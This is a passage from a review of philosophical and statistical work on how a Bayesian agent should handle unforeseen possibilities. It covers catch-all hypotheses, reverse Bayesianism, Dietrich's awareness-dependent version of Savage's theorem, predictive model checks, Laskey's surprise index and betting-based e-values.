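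In his master's thesis, *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, Romanovskiy (2022) agrees that the catch-all should have neither a prior nor a likelihood, and considers this the best available way to include one. But he finds that the existing arguments for always including a catch-all fail. In *Probabilities for new theories*, Maher (1995) is more optimistic about ordinary Bayesian theory. He holds that it already allows one to say what sort of method should assign probabilities to new theories, and lets the probabilities of existing theories change as a result.

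### Is the catch-all defective?

De Canson reconstructs the case against the catch-all as an argument with three premises:

1. Catch-all propositions are unintelligible, because the agent cannot specify their content.
2. Unintelligible propositions are intractable, because there is no principled way to assign them a probability.
3. One should reject any account that requires intractable propositions.

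We should therefore reject any account that requires a catch-all. Richard Bradley, for example, asks on what basis we could choose a probability for the catch-all when we know nothing about the possibilities we are unaware of.

De Canson concentrates on the second premise. Suppose a friend gives you a wrapped book, and the only kinds you can think of are novels and poetry collections. If you know that your friend loves experimental literature, you have good reason to believe that the book is probably something else, even though you can't say what. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many successful theories later proved false may have good reason to expect current theories to prove false too. We can therefore have evidence about a proposition without being able to specify its content.

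She also doubts anybody can make the first premise precise. If a proposition is intelligible only when you can list all its instances, "the book is a novel" is unintelligible, since nobody can list every novel. If you only have to recognise an instance when you see one, the catch-all is intelligible too, because you could tell that a book was neither a novel nor poetry. Some explicit hypotheses are also as obscure to the agent as any catch-all. Somebody with no training in physics may know that supersymmetry and quantum gravity are candidate theories without understanding either.

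She argues that the third premise would exclude far too much. It can be very hard to assign a probability to an ordinary hypothesis when the evidence is unclear, and Bayesians use their theory for exactly such cases. Difficulty is also a matter of degree. If your friend often talks about experimental literature and never about novels or poems, it may be easier to estimate the probability of "something else" than to decide between the other two.

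De Canson adds that standard Bayesian theory requires catch-alls anyway. An agent who can assign a probability to a proposition must also be able to assign one to its negation, and "neither a novel nor poems" is the negation of "a novel or poems", just as "it will not rain" is the negation of "it will rain". On her view, someone who thinks of short stories has only divided "something else" more finely.

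Her examples refute the claim that one can never have a reason to give the catch-all a particular prior. It is less clear that they help with its likelihood, which is what Salmon called intractable. When de Canson quotes his remark, she substitutes "probability of" for his words "likelihood on", although she acknowledges elsewhere that he stressed the likelihood. With the book, you may be able to estimate both. You have handled many books other than novels and poetry, so if the parcel is unusually thick, you can ask how often such books are that thick. By contrast, a physicist in 1900 with good reason to expect Newton's theory of gravity to fail would still not have known how much its unknown successor would require starlight to bend near the Sun.

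The physicist may still be able to estimate the likelihood of evidence in broad terms. The history of science might show, for instance, how often theories that later proved false had already made bad predictions, which could give a rough probability, given the catch-all, that the current theories will predict badly. But to apply Bayes' rule to each new measurement, the physicist needs the probability of that particular measurement given the catch-all. De Canson's argument can justify a prior for the catch-all, but it does not provide these likelihoods.

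### Predicting a new species

You can more easily assign a probability to next observing a kind of thing you have never seen, because you can describe this event without knowing anything about the kind. Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, considers a naturalist who records the animals in an unfamiliar region. She may expect to see crows, but a giant panda would be a complete surprise. In 1838 the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed a rule for such cases but did not justify it.

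De Morgan extended a rule of Laplace's for a known number of kinds, t. If a naturalist has seen N animals, of which nⱼ were of kind j, then under Laplace's rule the probability that the next animal is of kind j is (nⱼ + 1)/(N + t). De Morgan added 1 to the denominator, which leaves a probability of 1/(N + t + 1) for a kind not on the list.

Zabell shows that drawing balls from an urn produces the same probabilities. The urn starts with one ball of each known colour and a black ball, which he calls the *mutator*. If you draw a coloured ball, you put it back with another of the same colour. If you draw the mutator, you put it back with a ball of an entirely new colour. The mutator can also have a weight θ, which makes it more or less likely to come out than a coloured ball. If the urn contains only the mutator at first, so that there are no known kinds, the probabilities after n draws are

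P(next is a new kind) = θ / (n + θ)

P(next is kind j) = nⱼ / (n + θ)

Suppose that θ is 1 and the naturalist has seen nine animals: five crows, three finches and a panda. The next animal will be a crow with probability 5/10, a finch with probability 3/10, another panda with probability 1/10, and something new with probability 1/10.

One can also derive these formulas by starting with a fixed number of kinds. The Cambridge logician William Ernest Johnson generalised Laplace's rule to (nⱼ + a)/(n + ta), where a is a positive constant. If the naturalist has seen k of the t kinds, the unseen kinds have a total probability of (t − k)a/(n + ta). As the number of kinds grows without limit and a shrinks so that ta stays equal to θ, this total approaches θ/(n + θ). With a thousand kinds and a equal to 0.001, the probability of a new kind after nine animals of three kinds is 0.0997, close to the limit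 of 1/10. The mathematician J. F. C. Kingman studied this limit in the 1970s, and Zabell uses his work to justify De Morgan's rule.

The justification relies on a symmetry assumption, which Zabell expresses in terms of *partitions*. The naturalist has no names for the kinds in advance, so she records only which animals were alike. Her record is a partition of the sightings into groups, such as "the first and third together, the second on its own". Her beliefs are *exchangeable* if the probability of such a record depends only on the sizes of the groups. She must then consider this record exactly as probable as "the first and second together, the third on its own". In effect, neither the order of the sightings nor the identity of the species matters.

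Kingman proved that anyone with exchangeable beliefs reasons as though each sighting were an independent draw from a population with fixed but unknown proportions. A naturalist who walks from a wood into a marsh should not reason this way. She may see nothing new for an hour and then five new species in ten minutes, even though under θ/(n + θ) the probability that the next sighting is a new species falls with every sighting.

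Exchangeability alone does not produce the formula. Johnson's rule also assumes that the probability of a kind depends only on how often it has occurred and on the total number of observations. Zabell objects to this assumption with the example of a die that favours one unknown face, while the other five are equally likely. In a hundred rolls, the first face comes up 20 times. If each of the others comes up 16 times, the first is probably the favoured face, and its chance of coming up on a roll is about 0.2. But if the second face comes up 40 times, that is probably the favoured one, and the best estimate for the first falls to 0.12, even though its own count is still 20.

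The formula for a new kind has a similar weakness. With θ equal to 1, the naturalist gives the next animal a 1/10 chance of being a new kind whether her first nine were all crows or belonged to nine different species. With θ equal to 10, the chance is 10/19 in both cases. She can do better by giving θ a prior of its own. Nine animals of one species would favour a θ of 1 over a θ of 10 by almost 5,000 to 1, and nine different species would favour 10 over 1 by about 20,000 to 1. She would then expect more new species in a region where she has already found many.

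In *Inductive Learning in Small and Large Worlds*, Huttegger (2017) argues that one can apply Bayesian methods to whatever information is available, even without fully knowing the structure of the situation. However, he argues that an analysis limited to this information cannot establish that a learning rule is rational in a larger context. In a book chapter, *Large Worlds* (Huttegger, 2017), he studies learning models that leave room for conceptual change, as an alternative to models that assume a fixed set of states, acts and outcomes.

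The same method could sometimes give the food inspector a probability for her catch-all. Suppose her agency has records of nine earlier inspections in which all five dishes tested positive, and has traced the cause of each. If the agency treats causes as species and sets θ at 1, the next such case has a 1/10 chance of having a new kind of cause. This figure already takes the five positives into account, because all nine cases had the same test results as hers, so she does not need their likelihood under the catch-all. But if she then tests a sixth dish with a fresh pack of strips and the result is negative, she will need either records of earlier cases that also had that result or its likelihood under the catch-all, which nobody can give her.

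## Changing beliefs when a new possibility is discovered

When the food inspector thought of contaminated test strips, the odds between her two kitchens stayed the same. This seems right, because a contaminated strip would turn positive in either kitchen. But other discoveries bear on the hypotheses an agent already had, and philosophers disagree about whether one rule can cover both cases.

### Refinement and expansion

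De Canson's wrapped book, which the recipient expects to be either a novel or poems, also illustrates several ways in which awareness can grow.

| Type of growth | What occurs to the recipient | Possibilities afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | Books can be paperbacks or hardbacks | Paperback novel, hardback novel, paperback poems, hardback poems |
| Internal | Poems can be in verse or in prose | Novel, verse poems, prose poems |
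| Lateral | The book could contain short stories | Novel, poems, short stories |

Orthogonal and internal growth are *refinements*, because they only split old possibilities into finer ones. Lateral growth looks like an *expansion*, because short stories are neither novels nor poems.

De Canson counts lateral growth as a refinement too, because it divides the catch-all. If the recipient began with probabilities of 0.5 for a novel, 0.3 for poems and 0.2 for something else, short stories take part of the 0.2, and the novel and poems can keep their probabilities. She describes all awareness growth as an increase in discernment, in which the agent learns to distinguish things previously lumped together.

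Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, treat expansion as a separate kind of growth in awareness. In their example, a filmgoer knows that the local cinema will show either a thriller or a comedy, in either French or German. If she realises that the language may be easy or difficult, her four possibilities become eight, each with a longer description. If she realises instead that the film could be a drama, she has six possibilities, and the description "French drama" is as long as "French thriller". Steele and Stefánsson accept that an agent may count "something else" among the possibilities, but they doubt that rationality requires it and want a model that leaves the question open.

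Without the catch-all, the recipient of the book starts with a probability of 0.625 for a novel and 0.375 for poems. To make room for short stories, the recipient has to lower the combined probability of these two, and needs to know how much to take from each.

### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that the old probabilities should all shrink in the same proportion. If P is the agent's probability before the discovery and P⁺ her probability after it, then for any two old possibilities A and B that she did not rule out,

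P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Mahtani (2020) illustrates the rule with tomorrow's weather in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*. You give cold rain a probability of 0.4 and cold snow 0.1, and divide the other 0.5 among other kinds of weather. Then you realise that it might be misty. If you give mist 0.2, say, every other probability shrinks by a fifth, so cold rain drops to 0.32 and cold snow to 0.08, and cold rain is still four times as probable as cold snow. If you later rule out mist, Bayes' rule divides each remaining probability by 0.8 and restores the original numbers, which is why Karni and Vierø call their rule *reverse Bayesianism*.

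They derive the rule from preferences. Before you thought of mist, a ticket that pays 1 unit for rain and a ticket that pays 4 units for snow were equally good, since each was worth 0.4. Neither ticket pays anything if it is misty. Karni and Vierø assume that if two acts have the same outcome in every newly discovered state, the discovery should not change which one you prefer. The two tickets must therefore still be equally good, which requires P⁺(rain) × 1 = P⁺(snow) × 4. (They also assume that the discovery doesn't change your preferences among lotteries with familiar prizes.)

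The rule can also raise a probability from zero, which Bayes' rule cannot do. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out. Mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about both the bowls and the fever, but had not considered the possibility that the bowls could help spread the fever. When somebody discovers such a link, the rule assigns some probability to the states that contain it and reduces the probabilities of all the other states by the same proportion.

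Karni and Vierø leave open how much probability the new states should receive. They reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not tell an agent which prior to start with either. The comparison is fair, but an agent who has just thought of mist still needs a basis outside their theory for the probability of 0.2.

### When the discovery is itself evidence

The assumption about the tickets is plausible only if thinking of mist gives you no information about whether rain is more likely than snow. Steele and Stefánsson describe cases in which a new possibility does change the relative likelihood of the old ones. In one, your partner has told you that she is working late, but you see her enter your best friend's house. You become convinced that they are having an affair and are not merely friends. Then somebody suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party for you.

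Suppose you had given an affair 0.9 and friendship 0.1, and you now give these probabilities:

| Possibility | Probability |
|---|---|
| They are having an affair | 0.45 |
| They are friends planning a party | 0.50 |
| They are friends meeting for some other reason | 0.05 |

The odds of an affair against friendship have fallen from 9 to 1 to 9 to 11, so you have broken the rule. A defender could reply that "friendship" used to mean friendship without a party, and that the odds of an affair against that hypothesis are still 9 to 1. Steele and Stefánsson consider this reply ad hoc, since you would naturally say you had been wondering about the same friendship all along. The reply also makes the rule less useful, because you can't apply it until you know which meaning each old hypothesis had.

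They argue that the rule can fail for refinements too. Richard Bradley had held that if you discover only that your categories were too coarse, you have no reason to change their probabilities. Suppose the filmgoer thinks that a thriller and a comedy are equally likely. She then realises that films also differ in how difficult their language is, and thinks that the cinema's owner, who is simple-minded, would probably choose an easy one. She associates easy language with thrillers. If she gives easy language a probability of 0.8, and a thriller 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.3 if it is difficult, her probability for a thriller rises to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

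Steele and Stefánsson argue that, although she already knew about the owner, she could not have drawn this conclusion before she thought of difficulty of language, which connects the owner to the type of film. They also respond to the objection that her awareness first grew with the old ratios intact and she then changed her mind for some other reason. They reply that nothing happened to cause a second change, since she received no new information about the owner or the programme.

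They also consider a weaker principle, which requires only that the agent's new probabilities, conditional on one of her old possibilities being true, equal her old probabilities. The filmgoer's old possibilities still cover every case, so the principle would keep her probability of a thriller at 0.5 and fails for the same reason. They leave open whether it holds for expansions. They conclude that an agent need not keep any of her probabilities fixed when her awareness grows.

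Aronowitz, in *The Problem of New Theories*, objects that this account has so many degrees of freedom that it is hard to find a case that would count against it. She suggests that the right response to a new theory may depend partly on how the agent arrived at it, for example by analogy or by chance. Bayesian theory does not usually treat inventing a theory as rational or irrational, so it may be unable to determine how the probabilities should change.

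### The other tenant and the other tails

Mahtani shows that reading every old hypothesis narrowly, as "friendship without a party", sometimes gives the wrong answer, although the party example might suggest this repair. In her first case, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat. You hear singing in the shower and think the singer is equally likely to be the landlord or Bob. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. In her second case, somebody is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead.

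| | Before | A reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | Landlord 0.5, a tenant (Bob) 0.5 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 |
| Coin | Heads 0.5, tails (lion) 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 |

In both cases, you begin with two equally likely possibilities, and two descriptions of the second one ("Bob" and "a tenant", or "lion" and "tails") seem equivalent. You then learn that they are not. If you keep every old ratio between probabilities, "Bob" and "a tenant" must remain equally probable, so the other tenant has zero probability. You therefore have to give up one of the ratios. For the singer, you should keep the ratio between the landlord and Bob, but for the coin, you should keep the ratio between heads and tails and let the lion's probability fall.

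In 2019, Steele and Stefánsson proposed restricting the rule to pairs of hypotheses for which the discovery is *evidentially irrelevant*. This means that both hypotheses are incompatible with the new possibility, or that supposing the new possibility is true would leave the ratio between them unchanged. The restricted rule works for the singer, because neither the landlord nor Bob is the other tenant. But heads and the lion are both incompatible with Stonehenge, so the rule keeps them equally probable. If Stonehenge gets a probability of 0.2, heads and the lion each fall to 0.4, and a fair coin becomes more likely to land tails because the design on that side varies.

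Mahtani concludes that the old probabilities do not contain enough information to settle the matter. You must also have had some attitude towards the other tenant before he occurred to you. Suppose the singer shouts something that proves he is another tenant. You will be mildly surprised if this is your first visit to what looks like shared accommodation, but astonished if you have often stayed in this small flat with two close friends who tell you everything. The possibility had not occurred to you in either situation, and your explicit probabilities may have been the same. One explanation is that you had a probability for another tenant all along, which would have shown in how you would bet. Ordinary conditioning might then be enough. But Mahtani does not try to extend this explanation to radically new concepts, so it may not help a physicist who has yet to conceive of relativity.

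*Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos 2024) replies to Mahtani by dividing awareness growth into two stages. The agent first revises her set of possibilities, then extends her beliefs to the new set. Roussos argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second, such as reverse Bayesianism. For example, if you first decide that your old entry "tails (lion)" corresponds to "tails" in the new set, and that "a tenant (Bob)" corresponds to "Bob", then keeping the old probability ratios gives the right answer in both cases. But to decide this, you need to know that a coin's design does not affect how it lands, and that an extra tenant is an extra person who might be singing.

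De Canson observes that Mahtani, Roussos and the philosopher Richard Pettigrew all find that the rule's success depends on how one represents the growth in awareness, but they draw different conclusions. Pettigrew also examines whether the standard arguments for Bayes' rule extend to growing awareness. He finds that arguments which agree about how to respond to evidence do not all support the same norms when awareness grows.

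Some discoveries also eliminate old possibilities. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise the original theorem to allow for this. Reverse Bayesianism remains a sensible default when a discovery has no bearing on the relative probabilities of the old hypotheses, but the agent has to judge for herself when this holds.

### Dietrich's version of Savage's theorem

In Karni and Vierø's theory, a discovery never changes the utilities of familiar outcomes. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, starts from Savage's framework and lets both utilities and probabilities change. His agent moves between *contexts*, such as different times or different descriptions of a problem. In each context, she has a list of outcomes and a list of states, and each entry groups together outcomes or states that an all-knowing observer would distinguish. Either list can be incomplete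 or too coarse. A planner choosing an island site for a nuclear power plant may fail to foresee a tsunami, or may foresee one without considering which direction it might come from.

Dietrich proves that the agent satisfies six axioms, modelled on Savage's, if and only if she maximises expected utility in every context and revises her utilities and probabilities by three rules:

- **R1.** If an outcome is on the list in two contexts, its new utility is a × (old utility) + b, where a is positive and a and b are the same for all the outcomes that the two contexts share.
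- **R2.** The probabilities of all events that survive from one context to another change in the same proportion.
- **R3.** Enough events keep exactly the same probability in every context for one to be able to divide the world into such events, each as improbable as one likes.

R1 preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, and R2 is a form of reverse Bayesianism. The events in R3 can be sequences of tosses of a fair coin, whose probabilities do not depend on what else the agent has in mind. Savage's theory requires the agent to have infinitely many states at once, but Dietrich's agent can have a short list of states at any given time, provided she could refine it by thinking of more coin tosses. If there is only one context, his theorem reduces to Savage's.

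R2 depends on an axiom that extends one of Savage's postulates across contexts. If two acts have the same outcome whenever it is dry, the agent's preference between them should not depend on whether she thinks of dry weather as one state or as seventeen. This axiom is close to Karni and Vierø's assumption about the tickets.

Dietrich shows that choosing a suitable scale in each context does not always avoid the need to revise utilities. Suppose that in one context, the agent prefers a convertible to a sedan as strongly as she prefers a house to a flat. In another, she prefers the house to the flat as strongly as she prefers a beach holiday to a city break. In a third, she prefers the beach holiday to the city break twice as strongly as she prefers the convertible to the sedan. Any two of these contexts share only two outcomes, so R1 holds, but no single scale fits all three.

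R2 applies only to events that the agent still describes in the same way. In one of Dietrich's examples, the agent finds war between two countries fairly likely when she treats it as a single state. She then divides it into an attack by the first country and an attack by the second, finds each implausible, and concludes that war is unlikely. R2 allows this because the old state is no longer on her list. It also allows the filmgoer to change her mind about thrillers, since each of her old states has split in two.

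In Mahtani's cases, what R2 implies depends on how the modeller describes the old state. If it was "tails", it was too coarse, and splitting it leaves heads as the only surviving state, so R2 permits the probability of heads to stay at 0.5. If it was "lion", the list of states was not exhaustive, and R2 requires the probabilities of heads and the lion to fall in the same proportion. The modeller must choose a description before applying the theorem.

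### Agents who know they may be missing something

None of these rules explains what would make an agent look for a new possibility. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) study an agent who learns about causes by acting. Their *causal models* are sets of equations that state how each variable depends on others. The agent assigns probabilities to several such models, sets some of the variables, and observes some of the results.

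One example comes from colonial India, where a governor offered a bounty for dead cobras. In his model, people hunt the snakes and the population falls from 1 to 0. Each unit of snakes lowers his utility by 2 and paying the bounty lowers it by 1, so he expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. He has not considered that people might breed cobras to collect the money. When they do, some snakes escape, the population rises to 2, and his utility is −5.

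This result is *inexplicable* to the governor, meaning it has probability zero under every model he considers possible. Bayes' rule gives no posterior in this case, so Halpern and colleagues equip the agent with a *conditional probability system*, which specifies what she would believe if she learned that the true model was in any given set, including sets she had given probability zero. After an inexplicable observation, she abandons her current models and adopts the beliefs that the system specifies for the models that could have produced that observation. The governor switches to a model that includes breeding and withdraws the bounty.

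The researchers regard these fallback beliefs as an observer's account of how the agent will react, so the agent need not be aware of them in advance. The researchers assume that the governor will arrive at the correct model, so the example does not explain how anyone would come to think of breeding.

The trigger is also very hard to set off, because an improbable observation is not enough. In another of their examples, the agent chooses repeatedly between two actions, which we can picture as pulling a left or a right lever. Under one of her models, the right lever pays out 75 per cent of the time and the left 50 per cent, and under the other the figures are reversed. In fact, each lever pays out half the time. If she keeps pulling the right lever, it pays out less often than the first model predicts, so she comes to favour the second model and switches to the left. The same thing then happens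 with the left lever, and she keeps switching forever. She never abandons either model, because any sequence of wins and losses is possible under both.

An agent can also avoid inexplicable evidence through her own choices. Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe whose members pray before dawn every day because they believe the sun would not rise otherwise. They never skip a day, so they never see a sunrise that their model cannot explain.

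The governor and the tribe are certain that their models include the truth. An agent who is *introspectively unaware* doesn't know what the missing models are, but she knows that some may be missing. She cannot just move a little probability onto them, because without a model's equations she cannot calculate how likely the model makes any observation or what her actions would lead to if it were true.

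Halpern and colleagues instead give her a number ξ(a) for each action a, her probability that it will produce something inexplicable, and a number v*, her estimate of how much such a discovery would be worth. The value of an action is then

V(a) = ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × K(a)

Here K(a) is the value she expects from the action if nothing inexplicable happens. It includes the immediate utility and the discounted value of her later choices, which may lead to discoveries.

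Suppose a familiar action has a K of 10 and no chance of a surprise, while an untried one has a K of 7 and a 0.2 chance of a surprise. If v* is 20, the untried action is worth 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 7 = 9.6, so the agent stays with the familiar one. If the familiar action were worth only 9, she would try the new one. An agent without introspective unawareness would compare 9 with 7 and keep to the familiar action. Such an agent may also experiment, but only to find out which of her existing models is true. Halpern and colleagues point out that the prospect of a discovery matters only when the agent's known options are poor. A member of the tribe might therefore skip the prayer once if life under the ritual were bad enough and a discovery seemed valuable enough.

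This approach requires less of the agent than a catch-all hypothesis does, since she needs only the probability of some surprise and not the likelihood of each particular observation. But she still has to guess both numbers. The researchers allow ξ to change with experience but don't specify how. One natural choice would be to lower it whenever an action produces a result that her models can explain. In the two-lever example, her models can explain every result, so she would become more and more confident that no model was missing, although both of hers are false.

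## Testing the whole set of hypotheses against the data

If an agent's hypotheses allow every possible result, no result can force her to abandon them, but an observer may still see that they are all wrong. Suppose a coin lands heads, tails, heads, tails and so on for 100 tosses. The agent assumes that the tosses are independent and gives every bias from 0 to 1 equal prior density. By the end she is confident that the bias is close to 0.5. She gives heads a probability of exactly 0.5 on the next toss, while an observer who has noticed the pattern expects heads.

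Her marginal likelihood does not reveal the mistake. Under her model, the probability of a sequence depends only on how many heads it contains. For any particular sequence with 50 heads it is

P(sequence) = ∫ θ⁵⁰ (1 − θ)⁵⁰ dθ = 1 / [101 × C(100, 50)] ≈ 10⁻³¹

Here θ is the bias and C(100, 50) is the number of sequences with 50 heads, about 10²⁹. The alternating sequence is as probable as any jumbled one with 50 heads. Like the food inspector's low marginal likelihood, the figure means little until one compares it with, for example, the other data the model could have produced or another model's predictions.

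### Comparing the data with the model's predictions

The British statistician George Box chose the first comparison. Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, split the joint probability of the data y and the parameters θ into two parts:

p(y, θ) = p(θ | y) × p(y)

The posterior p(θ | y) is for estimating the parameters, and p(y) is for criticising the model. The value of p(y) for the actual data is the marginal likelihood. Its values for all the data sets that might have occurred make up the *prior predictive distribution*:

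p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ

A *prior predictive check* calculates how probable it was, under this distribution, that the data would be at least as unusual as they are. Box's general measure adds up the probabilities of all data sets that are no more probable than the observed one. For the alternating sequence the total is 1/101, or about 1 per cent, because under a uniform prior the sequences with exactly 50 heads are the least probable. Every other sequence with 50 heads gives the same total, including the ones an ordinary fair coin would produce, so the low figure does not show that the alternation is unusual.

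A more informative check uses a chosen feature of the data, called a *test statistic* and written T(y). The number of heads is a poor choice here because all 101 counts are equally probable under the uniform prior, so no count could have been surprising. The number of switches, from heads to tails or back, is much better. The alternating sequence has 99 switches. A fair coin would average 49.5, with a standard deviation of about 5, and a biased coin would average fewer. Only two sequences have 99 switches, so the prior predictive probability of so many is about 2 × 10⁻³¹. This is almost as small as the probability of the sequence itself, but it is more informative because most sequences have far fewer than 99 switches.

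A *posterior predictive check* uses the fitted model instead. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, describe how statisticians simulate new data sets, yʳᵉᵖ, from the distribution

p(yʳᵉᵖ | y) = ∫ p(yʳᵉᵖ | θ) p(θ | y) dθ

and see whether the real data resemble them. If they want a number, they calculate the probability that T(yʳᵉᵖ) is greater than T(y), but they prefer graphs. For the alternating coin, the simulated sequences have about 49 switches on average, and the probability of 99 is about 10⁻³⁰. The simulated sequences also have about 50 heads on average, so this check on the number of heads finds nothing wrong either.

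The posterior predictive check uses the data twice, once to fit the model and again to test it, which makes some failures harder to see. Suppose the agent's prior had been more concentrated around a half, as if she had already seen nine heads and nine tails, and the coin then landed heads 90 times in 100. Before the tosses, she would have expected 50 heads with a standard deviation of about 12, so 90 is 3.3 standard deviations too many. After fitting the model, she expects about 83 heads in a repeat of the experiment, with a standard deviation of 5, so 90 is only 1.3 standard deviations away. The prior predictive check therefore shows a conflict between the data and her prior that the posterior predictive check hardly shows. Mayo (2016), in *Gelman at the PSA*, reports that Gelman answered a similar complaint by saying that such a check passes because the model fits that feature almost automatically,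 and that this is not a problem. His answer is reasonable if the aim is to find out where the fitted model fails, but a passed check is then weak evidence that the model is right.

### Conflict and surprise

A program that works with one small model at a time also needs some sign that the model doesn't apply. Laskey (2013), in *Conflict and Surprise*, gives the example of a medical system that confidently misdiagnoses a patient because it does not know about the patient's disease. In her account, the modeller assumes a context that is very probable but not certain. If ε is the prior probability that the assumption is false, then after evidence e the odds that it is false are

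[ε / (1 − ε)] × P(e | assumption false) / P(e | assumption true)

The probability of e if the assumption is false is the likelihood of the catch-all hypothesis, which nobody could supply. Laskey points out that anyone who had already worked it out would not need a warning. She instead uses a *straw model*, a simple rival that nobody has to believe but that is likely to fit better than the main model when the main model fails.

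One straw model treats all the items of evidence as independent. It underlies a measure of *conflict* that the computer scientist Finn Jensen and his colleagues proposed in 1990:

conflict = log₂ [P(e₁) × P(e₂) × ... × P(eₖ) / P(e₁, e₂, ..., eₖ)]

Symptoms of the same disease tend to occur together, so their joint probability is usually higher than the product of their separate probabilities. A high positive value suggests that the combination is typical of no disease in the model. Laskey generalises this to an index of *surprise*, in which S is any straw model chosen in advance:

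surprise = log₂ [S(e) / P(e)]

She proves that if the main model P is right, the probability that the surprise exceeds K is less than 2⁻ᴷ. In every case where the surprise exceeds K, S(e) is more than 2ᴷ times P(e). The probabilities of these cases under S add up to at most 1, so under P they add up to less than 2⁻ᴷ.

What the index can detect depends on the choice of straw model. For the alternating coin, the conflict is 3.0, and under the agent's model the probability of a conflict at least this high is at most one in eight. Every other sequence with 50 heads also scores 3.0, the highest possible score for 100 tosses. If the straw model is instead a coin that switches between heads and tails at an unknown rate, with all rates equally likely, it gives the alternating sequence a probability of 1/200, and the surprise is 95.

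A rare case that the model already covers can also produce high surprise. Suppose one common disease causes a cough with probability 0.9 and a rash with probability 0.02, a second, about equally common, does the reverse, and a third causes each symptom with probability 0.9 but affects only one patient in a thousand. A patient with both symptoms then produces a conflict of 3.5. Laskey suggests looking for independent evidence of the rare hypothesis. If the patient tests positive on a test that detects 95 per cent of cases of the third disease and gives a false alarm once in a thousand, the conflict falls to −0.9. If the test is negative, the modeller has more reason to suspect that the model is missing a disease.

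### Replacing a prior that failed

The economist Pietro Ortoleva builds a threshold into the agent's own rule for changing her beliefs. Ortoleva (2010), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, wanted to describe people who follow Bayes' rule in normal times but overreact to unexpected news, such as an investor who drops her economic model after a financial crisis. The agent has a prior over priors, ρ, and starts with the prior π to which ρ gives the highest probability. When she learns that event A has occurred, she applies this rule:

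- If π(A) > ε, she keeps π and conditions it on A.
- If π(A) ≤ ε, she chooses the prior π′ with the highest value of ρ(π′) × π′(A), and conditions that on A.

Ortoleva replaces dynamic consistency, the usual axiom that leads to Bayes' rule, with a requirement that rules out certain cycles. If learning A would make the agent sure of B, learning B would make her sure of C, and learning C would make her sure of A, then her preferences must be the same after all three. Together with standard axioms, this requirement is equivalent to the threshold rule. Dynamic consistency holds if and only if the smallest threshold that fits her behaviour is zero, in which case she abandons her prior only after events that had zero probability under it.

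Suppose ρ gives 0.9 to the model of independent tosses and 0.1 to the switching coin, and the threshold is 0.01. The agent hears that ten tosses alternated perfectly. Her original prior gave this a probability of 1/2,772, which is below the threshold, so she reconsiders. She multiplies each model's weight under ρ by the probability that model gave the sequence. This gives 0.9/2,772 ≈ 0.0003 for independent tosses and 0.1/20 = 0.005 for the switching coin, so she adopts the switching coin.

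The threshold contributes little to this success. Every sequence of ten tosses except ten heads or ten tails would have had a probability below it, although after most of them she would have chosen her old prior again. If she had applied the rule to each toss separately, she would never have reconsidered, because she always gave the next result a probability of at least a third. An ordinary Bayesian who averaged the two models with the same weights would now give the switching coin a probability of 94 per cent. Ortoleva's agent recovers because the right model was already in the support of ρ. He argues that it can still make sense to use one model at a time, since considering more takes effort.

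An agent who changes their prior in this way violates Bayes' rule and so is exposed to a Dutch book. Weinstein (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, shows that the agent can suffer only small Dutch books if they follow Bayes' rule except on the rare occasions when a test leads them to abandon a model.

### Betting against the model

Recent work on sequential testing treats a test as a bet against the model. A bettor starts with a stake of 1 and divides it between heads and tails before each toss. The agent pays odds that are fair by her own forecasts, so a unit on a result that she gives probability p returns 1/p units. If the bettor had put a fraction q of the stake on the result that occurs, the stake is multiplied by q/p. After t tosses it is

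Eₜ = (q₁/p₁) × (q₂/p₂) × ... × (qₜ/pₜ)

If the agent's model is right, each factor has an average of 1, and the bettor cannot expect to gain. A non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 when a hypothesis is true is called an *e-value* for that hypothesis. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, give the main guarantee, *Ville's inequality*:

P(the stake ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

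Laskey's theorem gives the same bound for a single look at the data, since the surprise is the logarithm of such a stake. Ville's inequality holds however many times the bettor looks, so she can check the stake after each toss and stop whenever she likes. Someone who repeated an ordinary 5 per cent test of the number of switches after every toss would eventually reject even a correct model.

The bettor against the alternating coin starts by treating all switching rates as equally likely. If the coin switches at each of the first k opportunities, she then bets a fraction (k + 1)/(k + 2) of her stake on another switch.

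| Tosses | Probability under the agent's model | Probability under the switching coin | Stake | Lowest stake against any fixed bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/30 | 1/8 | 3.75 | 2 |
| 6 | 1/140 | 1/12 | 11.7 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 1/630 | 1/16 | 39.4 | 16 |
| 10 | 1/2,772 | 1/20 | 139 | 51 |
| 12 | 1/12,012 | 1/24 | 501 | 171 |

By the tenth toss, the stake has grown 139-fold. If the agent's model were right, the probability that the stake would ever grow that much would be at most 1/139.

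This guarantee applies to the agent's whole model, including the prior. Polson and colleagues stress that it does not automatically hold for each hypothesis within the model. For example, after two tosses of a fair coin, the bettor's average stake is 1.125, even though a fair coin is one of the agent's hypotheses. The bettor profits because the uniform prior makes repeats too likely at first. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, notes the related finding that comparisons of marginal likelihoods are unaffected by the choice of when to stop only under specific conditions on the prior and the hypotheses.

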